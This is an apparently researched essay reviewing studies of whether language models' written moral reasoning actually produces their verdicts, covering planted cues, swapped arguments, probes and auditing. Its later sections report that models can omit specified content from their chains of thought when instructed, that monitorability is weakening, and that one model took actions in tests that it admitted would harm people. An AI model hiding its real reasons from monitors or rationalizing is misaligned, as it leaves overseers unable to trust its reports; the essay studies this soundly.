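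The chain of command still doesn't settle some conflicts, such as how much an honest answer should give way to care for someone in distress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the document is weakest on such cases because many of its new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult ones. He otherwise considers the new version much like the old one, which he thought was solid.

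Models may not act on the values their developers publish. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. OpenAI is also exploring ways to train models on why the principles matter. By comparison, An and Du's model learned from points for its choices and vocabulary, and this training included no reasons to prefer one theory to another.

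To find out whether the reasons help, OpenAI could train two copies of a model on the same principles and explain the reasons for them to only one. It could then test both copies on new cases in which two of the principles conflict, wording each case several ways. The people who wrote the principles would record beforehand which verdicts they consider acceptable. If the copy that learned the reasons gave acceptable verdicts more often, and changed its verdict less when only the wording changed, there would be a good case for teaching the reasons.

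## Whether a model's stated ethical reasons produce its verdicts

A model that has learned the reasons behind its principles could still reach its verdicts some other way, then write reasons that fit them. Faithfulness is the degree to which a language model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Unfaithful reasoning is the model's version of rationalization, and it can happen even if the model has no stake in the conclusion.

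Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because a model produces text piece by piece and each piece is influenced by what came before, this reasoning can affect the verdict. But the model may already lean so heavily toward one answer that the reasoning makes no difference. If the model gives its reasons after the verdict, they can't have produced it, though they may still accurately describe what did.

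### Planting a cue

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a detail that shouldn't matter, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Suppose a hospital asks a model about the elderly patient 100 times, and the model recommends the nursing facility 40 times. The hospital then adds that the head of the department prefers the facility, and the model recommends it in 70 of the next 100 answers. About 30 of those 70 recommendations presumably depended on the department head's preference. If only 5 of the explanations mention that preference, around 25 omit something that changed the verdict. Nobody can tell which 25, because the model might have given any one of the 70 recommendations without knowing the preference.

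In general, models' explanations of their own answers are often unreliable. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which these explanations systematically misrepresented the causes of the answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, routinely did this.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine older models that experts, or most people, favored one of two answers, without giving any argument for it. Strongly worded cues reversed 37% of the moral verdicts that had matched the benchmark's answers and 37% of those that hadn't. On factual questions the models were more selective, correcting 40% of their wrong answers and abandoning 32% of their right ones. Asking the models to reason first made them more likely to follow the cue, whichever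 answer it favored.

In Kim and Flanigan's study, models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, about the rate expected from a coin flip. This weakens their conclusion that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad, because a model that doesn't know which answer the benchmark prefers can hardly be expected to resist only the pressure away from that answer. An endorsement alone can still overturn many moral verdicts, though models differed widely. Misleading cues reversed 13% of GPT-4o's verdicts that had matched the benchmark and 68% of GPT-4o-mini's. A model that openly writes that it is deferring to the experts is reasoning faithfully, even if it may be too easily swayed.

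### Swapping the argument

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes with it. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, recorded what models chose after their own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with a human expert's argument. When the expert's argument supported the original choice, models changed their choice in 1.3% to 9.3% of cases. When it opposed the original choice, they changed it in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases.

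This is the best evidence that written moral reasoning can change a model's verdict, because swapping the text would have made little difference if the verdict didn't depend on it. But an argument for breaking a promise usually makes it obvious which action it favors, so the models may have followed the conclusion without weighing the argument. Giving them a terrible argument for the same conclusion would help settle this. Even if a model follows any argument it is given, the arguments it writes itself could still be for the verdict it was already going to give.

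Deleting reasoning has produced less reassuring results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of the reasoning generally disrupted answers less than inserting a wrong value did. Larger models depended less on the written text than smaller ones, possibly because they continue the reasoning internally or have memorized the answers. These tests measured accuracy on facts and calculations, so the results may not carry over to ethics. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such tests, notes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model.

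### Reasons before and after the verdict

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues varied whether models explained themselves before or after deciding. They wrote 640 cases in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups differed in size and in characteristics such as age, sex and profession. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types, which the researchers had each classed as either about outcomes or about duties, rights and fairness.

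| Average across models | Reasoned first | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about outcomes | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Reasons about duties | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Extra lives saved, out of those possible | 79% | 64% |

(The first two rows convert the researchers' single score, which subtracts one share from the other.)

The last row compares the number of people saved when one group was larger. Models that decided first saved fewer people, and their explanations then referred more to outcomes. This would be rationalization if, as Samway and colleagues suggest, these models relied on associations learned in training between types of people and their value, and then built an outcome-based justification.

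The models may instead have given different reasons because they made different choices. The two columns come from separate prompts, and the decisions differed between them as well as the reasons. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals will naturally mention the doctor's future contribution to society, which counts as a reason about outcomes. Comparing only the cases in which a model chose the same group under both prompts would remove this problem.

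Samway and colleagues also found that reasons written beforehand were more closely related to how often models saved the larger group than reasons written afterwards were, as one would expect if the earlier reasons mattered more. But the correlations compare whole models. They show that a model that often mentions the number of lives also tends to save more of them, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causation.

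Asking for reasons first seems worthwhile, since the models saved more people that way, but more reasoning may not make verdicts steadier. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models that reason at length and found that their verdicts still changed a lot with the format of the question. When the models checked their own work in all three formats, their verdicts agreed across formats in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when they did no checking. Hard cases probably cause both the checking and the disagreement, so the checking may not do any harm. Still, seeing a model double-check itself is not evidence that its verdict is stable.

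### When the theory changes with the case

A model that applies a fixed ethical theory should cite the same theory from case to case. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026), a preprint, analyzed 14,306 responses from three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 5,000 invented workplace decisions. The researchers varied six features of each case, including how scarce resources were and how severe the outcome could be.

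Scarcity made the models 12.0 percentage points more likely to endorse a decision, and severe outcomes made them 11.3 points less likely to do so. The theories they cited changed too. Utilitarian reasoning was 6.7 points more common when resources were scarce, duty-based reasoning was 2.4 points more common when outcomes were severe, and reasoning about virtue and justice was 4.4 points more common when the case emphasized fair procedures. The researchers call this "adaptive rationalization" and infer that models pick a theory to justify whichever conclusion suits the context.

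The pattern fits rationalization and good ethical judgment equally well. Scarcity might push a model toward approval, and the model might then cite utilitarianism because it makes approval easy to defend. But a doctor with one ventilator left also has a reason to think about saving the most life that she wouldn't have with ten to spare. If she talks about outcomes in the first case and her patient's wishes in the second, she is responding to a real difference between the cases. Defenders of the four principles expect this kind of reweighting.

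A sensible theory should respond to scarcity and severity, so calling them "framing" assumes part of the conclusion. The experiments on philosophers avoided this ambiguity by changing the order of the cases, which nobody thinks should matter. The shifts in theory are also small, so most answers would probably have cited the same kind of theory anyway.

The preprint's other evidence comes from 24 experts who compared pairs of responses. They judged 58.7% of the differences they detected to be problematic, but they correctly identified the cause of a difference only 41.3% of the time. Someone who doesn't know that a response changed because the money had run out isn't well placed to say whether the change was justified. (The two percentages also add up to exactly 100, which may be a coincidence or a reporting mistake.)

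In a fairer test, researchers would ask the model beforehand whether a feature should affect the verdict, as Uhlmann and colleagues asked students about race. If the model answers that a budget shortfall in another department is irrelevant, but the shortfall still changes both its verdict and the theory it cites, the model has failed by its own standard.

### Switching theories along the way

Models also change ethical theories within a single answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), three models reasoned about 1,200 cases in four steps. Another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five theories: utilitarianism, Kantian duties, virtue ethics, and two that base morality on principles or rules people could agree to.

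The leading theory changed between 55% and 58% of consecutive steps, depending on the model. Only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same leading theory throughout. The leading theory at a step typically got only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change of emphasis could count as a switch, and the reasoning was less chaotic than it may seem. The instructions for the third step also told models to consider several perspectives, and all three models moved toward utilitarianism at that step. A person who considers duties and then consequences is doing what most ethics teachers recommend. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, holding models to one theory removed the accuracy gain from reasoning in steps.

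It is less clear whether the switches made sense. The researchers had a model rate, from 0 to 1, how well each answer justified its switches, and the average was about 0.19. Answers with no switches automatically scored 1 and account for nearly all of that average, so the scoring model must have found almost no switch justified. Yet when three people reviewed a sample, they called the switches logically justified in 94% of their 90 judgments. At least one of these measures is very inaccurate. The researchers call their score "faithfulness", but it measures whether a switch has a stated justification and can't show whether the reasoning produced the verdict.

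The researchers then tried to persuade two of the models to change their verdicts, using 20 answers that had kept to one theory and 20 that had switched between theories.

| Kind of persuasion | Kept one theory: gave way | Switched theories: gave way |
|---|---|---|
| New argument about consequences | 40% | 80% |
| Appeal to authority | 95% | 100% |
| Emotional manipulation | 70% | 85% |
| All three | 68% | 88% |

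Answers that switched between ethical theories were easier to overturn, mainly by arguments about consequences. The evidence is thin, because each figure in the first three rows is based on 20 attempts, and "gave way" includes verdicts that a model only modified. The reported p-value of .015 also assumes that the 120 attempts were independent, although each answer faced all three kinds of persuasion. The study also didn't control which answers switched, so a difficult case could have led a model to try several theories and also left it less sure of its verdict.

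The authority row is more worrying than the difference between the columns. Almost every verdict changed after an appeal to authority, including those from models that had cited the same theory at every step. If those verdicts had depended on the theory, the appeal shouldn't have changed them so easily.

### Contradictions within one theory

If a model uses only one ethical theory, switching theories can't explain its contradictions. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists about closely related versions of the same problem, such as a conflict between telling the truth and preventing harm.

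The researchers translated the answers into formal logic, in which an action can be obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and checked pairs of answers for contradictions. For example, two answers contradict each other if lying is always forbidden in one and permitted to protect a friend in the other. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from near zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the problem.

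The 78% figure probably rests on very few comparisons. Each model gave three answers per problem under each theory, which makes three pairs, and seven contradictions out of nine pairs would give 78%. The versions of each problem also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some answers may have differed for good reasons, and both people and AI used judgment in the translation into logic. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Still, if a theory determined a model's answers, one would expect compatible rules for such similar cases. A user who asks for a "deontological analysis" may get a different set of duties after rewording the question.

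### Looking inside the model

A model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so some researchers examine its internal activity instead. They often use a probe, a simple program that learns to predict a property of a text, such as which ethical theory it relies on, from the numbers the model computes while processing that text.

Huang and colleagues' probes predicted the mix of theories in a step 17% to 22% better than a guess based only on which step it was. But the researchers measured the model's activity at the end of each step, when it had just finished writing about duties or consequences, so the probes may have detected only the topic of the text. The researchers also altered the activity while the models wrote. Before the change, answers from both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory than when they switched. The change widened this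 gap in one model and erased it in the other. These results don't establish that either model uses a theory to reach its verdicts.

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) came closer to linking internal activity with decisions. The researchers trained separate probes in six models on cases about duties, utility, virtue, justice and common sense. A probe trained on duties worked fairly well on cases about virtue, while one trained on common sense did little better than chance on justice. So the models don't seem to represent all of ethics on a single scale from good to bad.

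They then looked for cases where the duty and utility probes disagreed. Each probe gives a probability, and its confidence is twice the distance of that probability from 0.5. The conflict score is the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the lower of the two confidences. If the duty probe gives 0.9 and the utility probe 0.2, the difference is 0.7, the lower confidence is 0.6, and the score is 0.42. If the utility probe instead gives 0.45, which is close to 0.5, its confidence falls to 0.1 and the score to 0.045.

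When the researchers asked a model about the same case ten times, its choices varied more on cases with high conflict scores. Perhaps the model has something like competing moral considerations inside it, and its verdict depends on which is strongest. But the difficulty of a case could separately cause both the disagreement between probes and the variation in answers. Xu and colleagues later found that their probes relied partly on superficial features of the benchmark's wording. They recommend caution, and users can't yet use probes to determine whether the theory a model cites is the one that decided the case.

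### Reasoning that leaves things out

Anyone who reads a model's reasoning to learn why it gave an answer assumes that the model hasn't left out the important part. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance by reporting that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even when users asked them to.

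In November, however, OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase this control. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, published its own tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report there that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

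According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. That limit offers little protection against omissions in ethical advice, which seldom needs more than a page or two of reasoning. The institute tested models only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use. The finding therefore shows that a model could hide what decided its verdict if told to, not that models usually do.

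Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model that can do this can presumably reach a verdict on most ethical dilemmas before it writes any explanation.

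### From reasons to conduct

A model's stated reasons can also fail to match its choices. Kasat and colleagues checked for this mismatch in more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They classified the reasons using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models' reasons belonged to the top two stages 86% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for people. Reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models paired higher-stage reasons with choices that the researchers linked to lower stages.

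The researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling", but it is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife, and someone can appeal to universal principles to defend either stealing it or not. The results are better evidence that models readily produce impressive moral language, whatever their verdict.

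A model that chooses an option in a dilemma is also still only saying what it would do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model often took an action in a test even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the action would harm real people. A company that wants to know how a model will behave should therefore watch it carry out tasks, because the model's answers to an ethics questionnaire may be a poor guide.

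### Does it matter if the argument is good?

One can reply that how a model reached its verdict doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good argument. Philosophers judge an argument by its premises and logic, regardless of why its author wrote it. If a model points out that the elderly patient's daughter could stay with her for a month, the ethics committee can phone the daughter. The suggestion is just as useful if the model had settled on "home" before it thought of the daughter.

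That is a good reason to keep using models for ideas and objections, but it relies on readers to check the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had people read models' moral reasoning with errors planted in it. They were worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented facts, which matters because unfaithful reasoning misleads mostly through what it leaves out. Their trust depended more on whether they endorsed the verdict than on whether they had found an error. They also reported more errors in error-free reasoning when the verdict went against the benchmark's answer. Readers seem to look hardest for flaws in arguments whose conclusions they dislike.

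An argument can also pass every check while an equally good argument for another option goes unwritten. The committee can get both by asking for the strongest case for each option in separate conversations. It can keep its own preference out of the requests, because a hint from the person asking may be enough to change the verdict.

Checking each argument on its merits is impractical when a model makes thousands of decisions. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to screen applications, and an auditor reads 50 of its explanations. All 50 might be sound, but the auditor wants to know how the model treats everyone else, and the explanations help with that only if they describe what decided the cases. The auditor would learn more by resubmitting old applications several times, some unchanged and some with only the applicant's name changed, and comparing how often the decision changes in each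 group.
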